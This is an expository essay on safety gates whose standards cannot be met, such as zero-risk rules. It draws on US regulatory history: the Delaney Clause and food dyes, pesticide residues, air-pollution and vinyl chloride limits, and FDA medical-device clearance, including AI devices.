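# Deployment gates that demand impossible standards, and their effect on safety practice

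## What a deployment gate is, and when its standard cannot be met

A deployment gate is a rule that forbids the use or release of a product until someone has shown that it meets a stated standard. Governments impose gates on many things that can kill people. In the United States, a new drug needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it goes on sale, and a nuclear plant needs an operating licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Some AI companies have set gates for themselves, promising to withhold a model until certain safeguards are in place.

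Most gates require something that a careful maker can deliver at some expense. A few require zero risk, no bias or complete proof, and there may be nobody who can meet such a standard or show that they have met it. An impossible standard might keep dangerous products off the market, but it might also delay products that would have saved lives, or lead companies to evade it. Lawyers and policy analysts have argued about these effects since at least the early 1980s, often in disputes over cancer-causing chemicals in American workplaces.

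### The parts of a gate

Describing a gate means saying who decides, what the standard requires, what evidence counts, and what happens when the evidence falls short. In *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, Peter Huber (1983) called gates "screening" and contrasted them with "standard setting", in which a business operates as it likes until an agency orders it to change. The FDA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, deal with chemically similar poisons, but the FDA mostly screens and OSHA mostly sets standards.

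The contrast matters most when nobody knows how dangerous something is. An agency that sets standards has to prove harm, and the courts will throw out its rule if the proof is weak. In 1980, the Supreme Court rejected OSHA's limit on benzene because the agency had not shown a "significant risk". The FDA does not have to prove harm to keep a new food additive off the market. It can reject the additive because it does not know whether it is safe.

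A gate therefore puts the cost of evidence on the applicant. In Huber's example, a pesticide needs $20 million of tests and its maker expects to earn $19 million from it. The maker never applies, even if the pesticide is completely safe. Delay also hurts the applicant, who earns nothing while waiting, whereas an employer facing a new OSHA rule saves money each month the rule is delayed.

A company, rather than a public official, may decide whether a system passes. When a company writes its own gate, the same people may set the standard, judge the evidence and profit if the system passes.

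### Four kinds of impossibility

A standard is self-contradictory when meeting one part of it means breaking another. A rule requiring a risk-scoring program to be fair under every common definition would be self-contradictory, because mathematicians have proved that some of those definitions cannot all be met at once except in special cases. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by the Stanford researchers Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, cites that result alongside looser conflicts, such as between protecting privacy and reducing algorithmic discrimination. These looser conflicts are trade-offs, which a regulator can settle by choosing between the competing goals.

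Other standards are unverifiable, meaning that a product may well meet them but no test anyone could run would show it. Suppose a law requires that an additive cause no tumours at all, and a laboratory feeds it to 100 animals and finds no tumours. The true rate could still be almost 3 in 100, because at that rate about one in twenty groups of 100 animals would have no tumours. If the laboratory tested 1,000 animals and found no tumours, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, and no number of animals would bring that upper limit to zero.

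A standard can also be impossible to meet with current techniques. Several proposed AI rules would require companies to put a hidden, machine-readable mark in any text their models generate. When Guha and colleagues wrote their essay, experts disagreed about whether anyone could do this reliably. New techniques could make such a standard achievable at any time, so any claim that it can't be met needs a date.

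Finally, one party may be unable to meet a demand alone. A developer who must pass a government audit before release cannot supply the auditor, and Guha and colleagues found no US agency with the staff or the position to conduct the audit.

One demand can run into several of these difficulties at once. The same essay discusses the proposal that every AI system should explain its predictions. Existing methods struggle with the most advanced systems, which is a technical limit. Specialists also disagree about which methods are good, so it is unclear what would count as compliance. Adding explanations may also make a system less accurate, but that drawback doesn't make the demand impossible to meet.

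### Five responses, and how to tell them apart

Companies and regulators can respond to an impossible standard in five ways. Gaming means meeting the letter of the requirement, or moving out of its reach, without gaining the intended safety. Paralysis means that products or rules stall because nobody can or will apply the standard. Quiet redefinition means that the people in charge keep the wording but accept weaker and weaker proof. Open revision means that they change the standard publicly and give reasons. Finally, the gate can act as a forcing function, making an organisation do safety work that it would otherwise have put off.

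A gate that lets almost nothing through may be paralysed, or it may be correctly rejecting a batch of bad products, and the two can look alike from outside. To tell them apart, an observer needs the wording of the standard over time, the evidence the deciders accepted for each approval, and a measure of harm that nobody has to report in order to get through.

Under paralysis, products stall even though no one has found a fault in them. Quiet redefinition is visible when two approvals made years apart use the same words but the later one relies on weaker evidence. An open revision has a date and a published explanation. Gaming is harder to detect because the paperwork is in order, and the best clue is that products keep passing while harm does not fall. Products just outside the rule are also worth checking. Huber noted that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) screened new pesticides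 and mostly left old ones alone, so a manufacturer could avoid the gate by continuing to sell an old product, whether or not it was safer.

A gate works as a forcing function only if it reduces harm through changes that firms were not already making. OSHA's 1978 limit on cotton dust in textile mills is a fair example, though it is a standard and not a gate. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by the research office that then served Congress, dust reductions under the rule cut crippling lung disease from 20 percent of the workforce to about 1 percent. Huber reported that OSHA had expected much less, estimating that 15 percent of textile workers would still get byssinosis, the lung disease that cotton dust causes. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the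 gap is large.

### Mendeloff's argument: strict rules, few rules

John Mendeloff, a policy analyst at the University of California, San Diego, made the best-known case against very strict standards in *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981). He thought that OSHA and the EPA were regulating too strictly, and that this was one reason they regulated too little.

Each further cut in exposure usually costs more than the one before. OSHA's rule on acrylonitrile, an industrial chemical, lowered the permitted level from 20 parts per million to 2, at an average cost of $3.5 million per cancer death averted. Mendeloff estimated that the final step, from 3 parts per million to 2, probably cost at least twice as much per death averted.

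A strict rule also takes more work to make. Until 1981 OSHA typically sought the strictest standard that would hold up in court. Defending such a standard required more evidence for judges and, from the mid-1970s, for White House reviewers too, so each rule took longer and occupied more of a small staff. Industry also had more reason to sue. The only major OSHA rule it didn't challenge was the one on acrylonitrile, which was less strict than technology allowed. Officials hesitated when the statute itself was strict. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to protect health with "an ample margin of safety" regardless of cost, which for a carcinogen might mean allowing no exposure, and the agency delayed its vinyl chloride standard for almost three years.

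Politics also matters. Mendeloff guessed that many people who would accept a rule that made an industry spend $1 billion a year to prevent 100 fatal cancers would balk at $100 billion to prevent 10,000, even though the cost per cancer is the same. This suggested to him that there is an unspoken "regulatory budget", which strict rules use up faster.

As a result, on this account, regulators issue a few very protective rules and leave many hazards unregulated. By 1981 OSHA had regulated 23 health hazards, 14 of them in a single rule that set no exposure limits, and had not acted on more than thirty other limits recommended by its sister research institute. The EPA had regulated four substances under the Clean Air Act's section on hazardous pollutants and was studying 36 others. Mendeloff compared issuing one new standard a year that cuts exposure by 95 percent with issuing five that each cut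 it by half. If every hazard killed 100 workers and deaths fell in proportion to exposure, the strict standard would save 95 people and the five moderate ones would save 250.

Mendeloff called the logic strong but the empirical case "much weaker", because nobody had done a cost-benefit analysis of the chemicals still awaiting regulation. He titled the 1981 article as a question and answered it in the subtitle of his 1988 book, *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation: How Overregulation Causes Underregulation at OSHA*.

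Cass Sunstein, a law professor then at the University of Chicago, listed several paradoxes, or rules that defeat their own purpose, in his 1990 article "Paradoxes of the Regulatory State". He argued that officials avoid using statutes that are very strict. He also argued that tough rules for new products keep older and sometimes more dangerous ones in service, which is close to Huber's complaint. A law that demands the best available technology, he added, discourages firms from inventing anything better, since a better device would become the next requirement.

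Mendeloff's evidence is about standard setting and applies only partly to gates. When OSHA delays a standard, the chemical stays in the factory, but a delay at a gate keeps a new product out, so any loss of safety comes from what people keep using or have to do without. Huber gave the example of drugs with no substitute that reached American patients years after other countries had approved them. A strict gate may still increase conflict and the amount of proof required, as Mendeloff described. Whether more people die as a result depends on how the excluded product compares with what it would have replaced.

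### The replies

Two law professors, Sidney Shapiro and Thomas McGarity, replied to Sunstein in *Not So Paradoxical* (1991), whose title responds to his. The article defends technology-based regulation, meaning rules that require what available technology can achieve without weighing the cost against the benefit, partly on grounds of fairness. David Driesen's *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection* (2005) later developed the fairness argument more fully. Pollution tends to do severe harm to a few people, selected by chance, while the cost of preventing it is spread thinly over many. Driesen argues that costs spread this thinly do not normally justify letting someone die. He thinks they start to count when a rule would shut plants across an industry, because particular people then bear heavy costs too.

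This is a serious objection to counting dollars per death, but it doesn't refute Mendeloff's main point. A worker exposed to a chemical that OSHA never got around to regulating is also a victim of chance, and has no protection at all.

The other reply is that the shortage of rules had different causes. In *Reorienting OSHA* (1989), Shapiro and McGarity had already attributed it to uncertain science, too few scientists, a research institute housed in a separate government department, and employers who gained from every delay. OSHA's top post was vacant for a total of 29 months between January 1973 and May 1986. They also reported that no health and safety agency had ever produced rules for more than three controversial chemicals in a year.

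That last figure looks too low. The Office of Technology Assessment lists five OSHA standards for particular substances in 1978 alone, and a sixth, for benzene, that the courts later set aside. If anything, this helps the reply, because it means OSHA once issued strict rules at a fast pace. *Unequal Risk* (2015), an investigation by the non-profit newsroom the Center for Public Integrity, credits the burst to influential unions and motivated officials, and says it ended when Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election. Mendeloff could answer that a run of costly rules would exhaust the public's patience and help bring on such a change. The history of this one agency fits both accounts, and strictness is probably one cause among several.

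### Testing the claim that a standard is impossible

All of this assumes that the standard cannot be met. That claim often comes from the party that would have to comply, which has money at stake and may also hold most of the information. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that OSHA learns what is achievable from site visits and surveys of the industries it is about to regulate. This makes it hard for the agency to demand much more than firms already do.

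Forecasts of how hard a standard will be to meet have a mixed record. The Office of Technology Assessment compared OSHA's predictions for eight standards with what happened. Standards that OSHA had judged feasible usually proved so, with a few failures, and in a good number of cases industry complied for considerably less than OSHA had estimated, sometimes with methods that its analysis had not emphasised. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) examined 25 environmental and workplace rules and found that the advance estimate of total cost was too high for 12 and too low for 6. Some of these overestimates are less encouraging than they seem, because they often came from errors about how much pollution the rule would remove, and a rule that removes less also costs less.

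Neither study shows that claims of impossibility are usually false, because both looked at rules that regulators had gone ahead with, and a standard that was out of reach would seldom have got that far. Each claim has to be checked separately, and the check depends on the kind of impossibility. Someone who says that a standard contradicts itself should be able to derive the contradiction. Someone who says that nobody can verify compliance should be able to calculate how much testing it would take. If the claimed obstacle is technique, the check is whether any firm already meets the standard. If it is another party's cooperation, the claimant should be able to name that party.

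When someone claims that a standard cannot be met, it also helps to ask which methods they have ruled out. OSHA proposed to limit hexavalent chromium, a cause of lung cancer among welders and platers, to 1 microgram per cubic metre of air. In 2006 it settled on 5, a level at which it expected between 10 and 45 extra deaths per 1,000 workers over a 45-year career. It said that ventilation, enclosures and better work practices could not reach 1 in a substantial number of industries. Respirators might have, but *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* shows that the agency leaves them out when it decides what is feasible. It still orders some workers to wear them, 3.5 percent of those exposed under the final rule compared with 9.5 percent under the stricter one. Wearing a respirator all day is uncomfortable and makes it hard to talk, which gave OSHA a reason to prefer the weaker limit but did not make the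 stricter one impossible.

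## Cancer-causing chemicals: US rules that allowed no risk

OSHA must consider what employers can achieve before it sets a limit, but Congress included no such requirement when it wrote the rules for chemicals in food. The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 required manufacturers to get FDA approval before selling a new additive, and James Delaney, a congressman from New York, persuaded his colleagues to add a sentence about cancer. Under this Delaney Clause, the FDA may not approve an additive once it has found that the substance can "induce cancer" in people or animals that swallow it, or once other appropriate tests have shown the same. The ban applies however small the dose or useful the additive. Congress passed nearly the same wording for colour additives in 1960 and for residues of animal drugs in 1968.

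Merrill (1988), a law professor who had been the FDA's chief counsel from 1975 to 1977, recounted the clause's history in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*. By his account, the FDA's parent department opposed the clause until Delaney agreed to leave the interpretation of animal tests to the agency's scientists. Officials told Congress that the clause changed nothing, because no carcinogen could pass as safe anyway. In 1960 the department's secretary, Arthur Flemming, explained that FDA scientists could use their full judgement in deciding whether an additive caused cancer, but not in setting a safe dose for one that did, because nobody knew how to set one. He promised that the department would ask Congress for authority to set safe doses if science ever provided a basis for doing so.

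Most additives could easily meet this standard because they had never caused a tumour in any test. For an additive that had, nobody could verify that even a small dose carried zero risk. Sometimes zero risk was also technically impossible to achieve, because the maker could not remove the last traces of a carcinogen from the food.

### Better instruments and more carcinogens

Delaney's supporters thought that few food ingredients caused cancer. In 1957 W. C. Hueper, a National Cancer Institute scientist who wanted a ban, could name four direct additives, eight colours and three classes of contaminants as likely targets.

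Advances in analytical chemistry allowed chemists to detect much smaller amounts of a substance. Until 1955, a chemist whose sample held less than 0.05 parts per million of a pesticide would usually report zero, in good faith. When FDA researchers examined 120 foods between 1980 and 1982, they found residues of 60 chemicals, 39 of them at levels that the methods of 1955 would probably have missed. A 1979 government report estimated that the smallest measurable amounts had fallen by a factor of up to ten million since 1930.

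Meanwhile, toxicologists were testing many more substances. The National Cancer Institute tested about 200 chemicals in eight years and judged 60 percent of them carcinogenic. The biochemist Bruce Ames noted that the testers may have picked suspicious chemicals, but said that even a true rate of 10 percent would be too high for a policy that assumed carcinogens were rare to work. Ordinary food also contained carcinogens, in the mould that grows on peanuts and in the charred surface of broiled meat. Merrill cites an estimate by the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto that nearly a third of cancers were related to diet, but that additives and pesticides accounted for no more than 1 percent.

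A food could pass in 1960 and fail in 1980 without having become any more dangerous. This was quiet redefinition in reverse, because the rule became stricter in practice although its wording stayed the same and no official had decided to tighten it.

Farmers gave cattle DES, for example, a growth hormone that causes cancer in animals. In 1962 Congress amended the clause to allow such drugs in livestock if inspectors using an FDA-approved method found no residue in the meat. Until 1971 the approved method detected none in beef liver if the farmer stopped the drug 48 hours before slaughter. Better methods then detected some, and the FDA extended the wait to seven days. By 1972 residues were showing up after seven days, and a study with radioactive tracers detected the drug 120 days after an implant. The FDA withdrew its approvals, lost in court over its procedure, and ended the use of DES in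 1979.

FDA officials concluded that the meaning of "no residue" could not depend on the newest instrument. In 1973 they proposed accepting a detection method if it could catch any residue that posed a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in 100 million, a figure they later relaxed to 1 in 1 million. Any residue the method missed would count as absent. Cooper's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985) notes that the agency published versions of this policy in 1973, 1977 and 1979 and was still revising it in October 1985. The FDA had begun to replace a ban with a risk threshold, though it could cite the 1962 amendment as permission.

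Elsewhere the FDA rarely relied on the clause, and Merrill counted only four occasions when it did so to keep a substance out of food. Companies seldom asked for approval of an additive that had already caused tumours, and the law's definition of food additives excluded ingredients that the government had approved before 1958 and pesticides on raw crops. The FDA also decided what counted as a positive test. Merrill thought the agency was probably more willing to find cancer in tests of a new additive than in tests of a familiar one.

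### Saccharin

Food companies had used the sweetener saccharin since the early 1900s, and diabetics relied on it. A Canadian government study then found malignant tumours in the male offspring of rats that had eaten it. In April 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin from food and soft drinks, and officials said the law gave them no choice.

Consumers, manufacturers and diabetics' doctors protested, and Congress barred the FDA from restricting saccharin based solely on the studies it already had, ordering a warning label instead. American Heritage's *FDA Targets Saccharine* gives the moratorium's length as 18 months, but Congress had renewed it four times by 1988. The FDA dropped its proposal in 1991. In 2000 the government's National Toxicology Program removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress repealed the remaining label rules.

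Saccharin is a poor example to use against zero-risk rules, though people often cite it. Merrill gives the FDA's estimate of the cancer risk as about 1 in 10,000 in one place and 4 in 10,000 in another. Either figure is at least a hundred times the level that the agency was starting to treat as negligible, so a rule that tolerated trivial risks would have prohibited saccharin too. The FDA could have based the ban on the ordinary requirement that additives be safe, and some critics suspected that it invoked the Delaney clause to discredit it. Merrill found the history consistent with that suspicion but found no proof. On the FDA's reading, neither the clause nor the ordinary safety requirement let it weigh an additive's benefits.

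The episode showed the FDA that Congress would rescue a popular product without changing the clause. Several bills to modernise the food safety laws did not pass. Officials who thought the clause unworkable now had good reason to think they would have to fix it themselves.

### The constituents policy

Until the mid-1970s, the FDA put off any systematic review of the colours that had been in use before 1960. In 1977 it demanded new tests, which revealed traces of carcinogens as impurities in several colours. Green No. 6, a dye used in drugs and cosmetics, contained p-toluidine, which causes cancer in animals. An older method had detected none, but a newer one measured an average of 393 parts per million. The dye as a whole did not cause cancer in tests, but the agency's practice, with a few exceptions, had been to reject any additive that contained a carcinogen.

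In 1982 the FDA announced a different reading of the clause, which became known as the constituents policy. Under this reading, the clause applied only to the "additive", meaning the substance that did the colouring. The FDA would judge an unavoidable impurity, or "constituent", under the general safety requirement by estimating its risk. For Green No. 6, it estimated a risk of between 1 in 15 million and 1 in 150 million, and approved the dye.

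Glenn Scott, who repeatedly sued the FDA, challenged its approval of a related dye, Green No. 5. He lost in *Scott v. Food and Drug Administration* (1984), when the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that the FDA's reading of its own statute deserved considerable deference. Merrill called the opinion perfunctory.

The policy also settled a dispute over a plastic drinks bottle made by Monsanto. In 1977 the FDA's commissioner, Donald Kennedy, had refused to approve the bottle because he concluded that some acrylonitrile, a component of the plastic, must pass into the drink. No instrument could detect any coming from the company's redesigned bottle, so Kennedy inferred its presence from tests on the earlier version. Monsanto therefore could not show that it met the standard, even when every measurement was zero. The courts told the FDA to reconsider, and in 1984 it approved the bottle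 on the ground that acrylonitrile was a constituent.

### Two dyes and a trivial risk

The constituents policy did not apply to a dye that itself caused cancer. Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, both used in cosmetics, caused tumours in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists estimated the lifetime risk to users as 1 in 19 billion at worst for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million at worst for the red. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had faced these worst-case risks, Red No. 19 would have caused about 27 cancers over their lifetimes, or fewer than one every two years, and Orange No. 17 would almost certainly have caused none.

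In August 1986 the FDA approved both dyes. It admitted that a literal reading of the clause forbade this, but claimed an inherent power to ignore risks too small to matter, which lawyers call *de minimis* risks. Any risk below 1 in 1 million would qualify. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued.

In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the group "with some reluctance". Judge Stephen Williams accepted that the risks were trivial. He noted that a person would run a one-in-a-million risk by eating one peanut with the permitted level of mould toxin every 250 days. He also saw that the clause could make people less safe. Congress had not demanded zero risk from substances that were toxic in other ways, so a company that could not use a carcinogenic dye with a risk of 1 in 20 million might switch to a toxic one with a risk of 1 in 10 million.

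None of this gave the FDA the power it claimed. In 1960 scientists had asked the House committee to give the agency almost exactly that discretion, and the committee had refused. Williams thought the refusal made some sense because cancer alarmed the public, legislators believed people could do without a few lipstick colors, and Congress could change the rule if it turned out badly. He suggested that it might now be time for Congress to change it.

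Shortly before the government filed its brief, the Justice Department had pressed the FDA to make a second argument. In new notices in March 1987, the FDA said that the dyes did not "induce cancer" within the meaning of the clause after all, because the tumours appeared only at very high doses. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that such tests rely on high doses because laboratories have few animals and little time, and that the FDA's own earlier findings had been unambiguous. The cosmetics industry then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The government opposed the request in the Justice Department's filing, *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen* (1988), and the ruling stood.

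Merrill asked in his subtitle whether the FDA had repudiated Congress's choice or adapted it to scientific progress. He found the court convincing on the law but considered the FDA's policy sensible. He thought the agency's risk estimates tended to overstate the danger, because they assumed high exposure and used cautious models. He also thought the alternative to estimating risk was ignorance. In his view, the agency's manoeuvres had probably raised consumers' cancer risk very slightly.

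The history supports judging some of these steps more harshly than others. The FDA published the constituents policy with its reasons, and a court could review it. That is close to open revision, though the agency had no power to amend the statute. The March 1987 notices are quiet redefinition, because they kept the words "induce cancer" but removed their meaning. Merrill also recorded a congressional committee's finding that FDA staff and the commissioner were at first unwilling to use the trivial-risk theory, and that the White House budget office appeared to have helped change their minds.

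He also noticed that the FDA's reinterpretations had mainly helped additives already on the market. He could list several that survived because of the reinterpretations, but found it hard to name a new one that had entered the market.

### Pesticides: the old ones stay

This favour to old products did more obvious damage with pesticides. The EPA, which sets the legal limits for residues on food, could weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks when setting the limit for raw tomatoes. But some residues concentrate when tomatoes are made into paste, and the law treated a concentrated residue as a food additive, subject to the Delaney Clause. The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) gave the fungicide benomyl as an example. If the EPA could not allow a residue in the processed food, it generally refused to let farmers use the pesticide on the raw crop, so a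 residue in tomato paste could keep a pesticide off tomatoes altogether.

The EPA applied the no-risk rule only to new chemicals. According to *California Ex. Rel. Van De Kamp v. Reilly* (1990), the agency barred a new pesticide if it caused cancer and became more concentrated when food was processed, but left in use older ones it had approved before anyone knew they caused cancer. A new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk therefore could not replace an old one with a larger risk, a problem the National Research Council called the Delaney paradox. The council recommended a single standard of negligible risk for all pesticides, old and new, on both raw and processed food.

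The EPA adopted much of this in October 1988. It would accept a residue that added no more than about one case of cancer per million people over a 70-year life. Szmedra and Ferguson, economists at the Department of Agriculture, described the change as a shift from zero tolerance to negligible risk. Opponents did not trust the agency with this discretion. The Los Angeles Times' *Opening the Door for Carcinogens* called the EPA highly politicised and complained that it had already used the policy to keep Alar, a growth regulator for fruit, and the fungicide captan on the market.

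The EPA's policy had the same flaw as the FDA's. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the EPA could not allow residues of four carcinogenic pesticides (benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin) in processed food, however small the risk. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that California growers used benomyl on about 40 crops that are processed and trifluralin on about 36. Even so, a spokesman for the state's Farm Bureau said that growers did not use the four widely on such crops and could probably find other chemicals or methods. He was more worried about which pesticides would come next.

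For a while little changed on farms. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the EPA had proposed to revoke the limits for processed food but had not yet revoked those for the raw crops. The EPA was also inviting comments on a petition that called its practice of linking the two sets of limits illegal and unsound. This paralysis left the old chemicals in use.

In 1996, Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and instead required "a reasonable certainty of no harm" for both raw and processed food. The act also required the EPA to consider the risks to infants and children and to review every existing limit within ten years. The new standard was looser than zero risk for processed food, but in some ways stricter for raw food, where the benefits to farmers had previously counted for more. The review mattered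 most for safety because it ended the protection given to old pesticides. Congress had the authority to revise the rule and did so openly, 38 years after the original clause and four years after a court ruling put pressure on it to act.

### Red No. 3

The 1996 Act left the clause in force for food and colour additives. Red No. 3, a bright pink dye used in sweets and cherries, had been under review for decades. In 1985 the FDA proposed postponing a deadline for it, and by 1987 the agency was considering whether the dye caused tumours in rats only indirectly, by a mechanism that might put it outside the clause. In 1990 the FDA ended the dye's use in cosmetics, including lipstick, but it remained legal in food for another 35 years.

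Campaigners petitioned the FDA in 2022 to apply the clause to Red No. 3, citing studies in which male rats developed cancer. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) revoked the dye's authorisation for food and for drugs that people swallow, "as a matter of law". The FDA's order (2025) gave food manufacturers until January 2027 to comply and drug manufacturers another year. AJMC's *FDA Bans Red No. 3 Artificial Dye in Food, Ingested Drugs* (2025) reported that there was no evidence of risk to humans.

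Outsiders had asked the agency to apply a rule it had been reluctant to use, as Public Citizen had done with the two cosmetic dyes. The agency had not discovered a new danger. An agency can leave an absolute standard unused for years, but anyone prepared to petition or sue may be able to get it enforced.

### Air pollution: seven pollutants in twenty years

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and limit them with an "ample margin of safety," which might mean a limit of zero for a carcinogen. A zero limit would have closed many factories, but because this was a standard rather than a gate, they kept running until the EPA acted.

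Between 1970 and 1990 the EPA issued limits for only seven pollutants: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene, arsenic and radionuclides. For most of that time it was unsettled whether the Clean Air Act required zero risk. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit ruled, in a case about vinyl chloride, that it did not. A few months later, in a case about dyes, the same court summarised that ruling as requiring the agency to decide "what risks are acceptable in the world in which we live". The Clean Air Act's phrase "ample margin" allowed that reading, but the wording of the Delaney Clause did not.

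In 1990 Congress rewrote the section. It listed 189 pollutants itself and told the EPA to set limits for each type of factory based on what the cleanest ones already achieved. For existing plants, a limit had to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent. This works like a comparator standard, since plants that already meet a limit show that it is achievable. Eight years after setting each limit, the EPA had to return to the question of safety by assessing the remaining risk and tightening the limit if necessary.

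The EPA missed many of its deadlines and the courts sent several rules back, but by the mid-2000s it had issued limits covering more than 170 types of industrial source. The contrast fits Mendeloff's argument that very strict rules lead to few rules, but does not prove it, because the 1990 law changed more than the strictness. Under the old section, EPA officials had to justify adding each chemical to the list, and each listing tended to provoke a dispute. In the 1990 law, Congress listed the chemicals itself and set a timetable. Those two changes alone would probably have produced more rules.

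### Vinyl chloride: the limit that industry could meet

In the same period OSHA quickly set a very strict limit on vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, and firms complied. In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich reported that workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a very rare liver cancer. The legal limit at the time was 500 parts per million. OSHA cut it to 50 as an emergency measure, then proposed allowing no detectable vinyl chloride in the air, and in October settled on an average of 1 part per million over an eight-hour shift.

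Manufacturers said that no available technology could meet the limit of 1 part per million and that the rule would shut the industry down. A study for their trade association estimated that a shutdown would eliminate up to 2.2 million jobs and between $65 billion and $90 billion of output. The manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in January 1975. OSHA conceded that plants could not reach the limit in every job in the near future. It expected them to reach it in most jobs most of the time, and workers would wear respirators where the air still exceeded the limit.

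The limit took effect in April 1975, and by the end of 1976 most manufacturers were meeting it in most jobs. They sealed leaks, cleaned reactors without sending workers inside, and stripped leftover gas out of the finished plastic. Goodrich licensed its stripping process to competitors. The Office of Technology Assessment put the industry's actual spending at between $228 million and $278 million, about a quarter of what OSHA's consultants had forecast. Campaigners often compare actual spending with the $90 billion figure instead. That exaggerates the forecasting error, because $90 billion was the estimated cost of closing the industry, not of meeting the limit.

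The rule made Goodrich and its competitors look for a way to reduce vinyl chloride exposure to 1 part per million. They had little reason to do so while the legal limit was 500. Doctors have recorded hardly any angiosarcoma among vinyl chloride workers who started after the mid-1970s.

However, OSHA had dropped its proposal for no detectable gas, and the limit it chose gave engineers a target. They could lower the amount of vinyl chloride in a factory's air without giving up PVC. The makers of Orange No. 17 had no comparable task, because the clause depended on what the dye did to laboratory animals, which no improvement in the factory could change.

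## Medical devices: proof of safety, and the easier route around it

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 require the maker of a high-risk device to give the FDA "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. Congress passed the amendments after injuries and deaths from the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that had gone on sale without federal review. FDA regulations consider a device safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks, so an artificial heart valve can pass even though some valves will fail. The maker normally has to run clinical trials to get through this process, known as premarket approval.

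The standard is demanding, but companies can meet it and the FDA can tell when they have. Most companies don't have to meet it, because section 510(k) of the same food and drug statute lets them sell a device after showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The FDA calls this "clearance" and reserves "approval" for the harder route.

### How the exception became the usual route

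Thousands of types of device were already on sale in 1976, and Congress let them stay on the market until the FDA could review them. Requiring trials only for new products that were nearly identical would have put their makers at a disadvantage, so Congress let those products be sold on the same terms as the old devices they resembled. This arrangement was supposed to matter less over time, as the FDA required full approval for the old high-risk devices and wrote performance standards for the moderate-risk ones. But the agency was slow to require the approvals and wrote hardly any of the standards.

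Companies began to claim equivalence to devices that had themselves reached the market that way, and Congress endorsed the practice in 1990. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) explains that the Safe Medical Devices Act let makers use devices introduced after 1976 as predicates, except those with premarket approval. The act also defined substantial equivalence. A new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, and if its technology differs, the maker must show that the device is as safe and effective and raises no different questions of safety. This comparator standard works only as well as the first device in the chain, which nobody may ever have tested.

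Jeffrey Shapiro, a lawyer at a Washington firm that advises device makers, counted 2,895 clearances and 44 premarket approvals in fiscal year 2013 and called the gap typical. The Institute of Medicine reported that 67 percent of the device types listed with the FDA between 2002 and 2007 were exempt from premarket review, nearly all of them low-risk.

Premarket approval takes far more effort than a 510(k). In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court put the FDA's average review at 1,200 hours for a premarket approval and 20 hours for a 510(k). The fees for fiscal year 2025 were about $541,000 and $24,000, respectively. Makower, Meer and Denend surveyed more than 200 companies for an industry-backed study in 2010 and found that bringing a device from concept to market cost an average of $94 million with premarket approval and $31 million with a 510(k). Some of that gap comes from the devices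 themselves, since an implanted defibrillator costs more to develop than a blood pressure cuff regardless of what the FDA requires.

Congress could not simply have closed the easier route, because the FDA would have needed about 1,700 full-time reviewers to spend 1,200 hours on each of the 2,895 devices cleared in 2013. Makers could not have met that standard alone, however good their devices, because FDA staff have to do the reviews.

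Makers of AI devices almost always use the easier route. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed all 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's public list up to June 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2 percent) were 510(k) clearances and 21 were premarket approvals. The other 40 came through De Novo classification, which Congress added in 1997 for low-to-moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. A De Novo device can itself serve as a predicate, and 22 of the 40 had opened categories in which the FDA later granted 181 clearances.

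The review pathways differ less in calendar time than in review hours. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined 952 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2024. The median review took 134 days for a 510(k), 264 for a De Novo request and 349 for a premarket approval, though the last figure is based on four devices. Individual 510(k) reviews took from 7 to 722 days.

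### How equivalence can drift

Surgeons were using mesh to repair hernias long before 1976. In 1996 the FDA cleared ProteGen, a mesh sling that Boston Scientific made for women with stress incontinence, as equivalent to older surgical materials. In 1998 it cleared a rival sling, Ethicon's TVT, as equivalent to ProteGen, although TVT used a different plastic and surgeons implanted it differently. A year later Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen because it was eroding through patients' tissue. TVT stayed on the market because recalling a device does not revoke the clearances based on it. Later trials supported TVT as a treatment for incontinence, but the FDA did not have those trials when it cleared the device.

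Mesh for prolapsed organs turned out worse. From 2002 the FDA cleared mesh that surgeons inserted through the vagina to hold up these organs, again by comparison with earlier mesh. A material first used in the abdominal wall had moved to a different part of the body, and no single step had seemed large enough to require a trial. Thousands of women reported pain, bleeding and erosion. In 2016 the FDA moved these products into the highest-risk class, which requires premarket approval. In April 2019, after such mesh had been sold for 17 years without that approval, the FDA ordered the last two companies to stop selling it because they had not shown reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

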